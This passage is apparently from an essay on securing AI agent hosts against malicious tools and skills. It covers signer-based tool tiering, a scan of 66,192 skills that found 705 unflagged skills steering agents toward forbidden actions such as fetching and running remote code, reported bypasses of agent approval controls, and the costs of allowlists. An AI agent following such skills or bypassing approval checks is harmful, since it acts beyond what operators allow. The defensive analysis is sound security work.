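A host that loads only tools approved by trusted signers can still load a malicious one if a signer approved it by mistake. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a defence for agents built into browsers, tries to reduce this risk by combining proof of origin with observed behaviour. Software outside the model assigns each tool to one of three tiers. It lets top-tier tools run, checks middle-tier tools further, and isolates or blocks bottom-tier tools. A tool without a valid credential goes to the bottom tier, whatever it claims about itself. But an attacker who operates from the same web origin as legitimate tools also receives a valid credential, so the host can then stop the attack only by detecting the harmful behaviour.

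A skill can pass an accurate audit and still lead an agent to do something that a particular operator would forbid. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 66,192 skills, of which 29,257 had clean results from three scanners and a further automated judge. It found 705 skills that carried no warning but would lead an agent towards a forbidden action. One publisher supplied 506 of them. Among the rest, 152 skills from 93 other publishers told agents to fetch and run code from the internet. This is often a normal way to install software, so the scanners were not necessarily wrong, but a bank's unattended agent might reasonably have to refuse it. The host therefore needs rules about actions as well as a list of approved skills.

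The host's own code also has to be sound. Wang and colleagues found ways to bypass approval controls in open-source agents, and checking signatures would not fix those flaws.

### Lost openness and power over the list

Default refusal also blocks harmless skills. In the large survey of seven registries, about 0.27% of skills were confirmed malicious. A host that refused a random selection of these skills because nobody had vouched for them would turn away about 370 others for each confirmed malicious one. Many would be of no use to that operator, but some would be useful skills written by hobbyists or small companies that couldn't afford an audit. Those skills would then attract few users, so auditors would have little reason to examine them.

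The case for refusing unapproved components is stronger when an agent runs unattended. Its operator has usually planned the job in advance, so she can approve the few components it needs and refuse the rest with little inconvenience. A strict list is more of a hindrance to a developer who is experimenting on her own machine, so her host could load unlisted tools under tight limits instead of banning them.

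Whoever keeps the list gains power over publishers. A host maker could favour its own components, charge for inclusion or remove a competitor, and call each decision a security measure. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* assigns the list to the operator, which avoids a single gatekeeper. A company with a security team could maintain such a list or combine lists from several auditors. Most individual users would probably keep whatever list came with their host, so the host maker would still decide which publishers most agents could use. Published criteria, a record of removals and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to detect, but someone outside the host maker would need the power to overrule its decisions.
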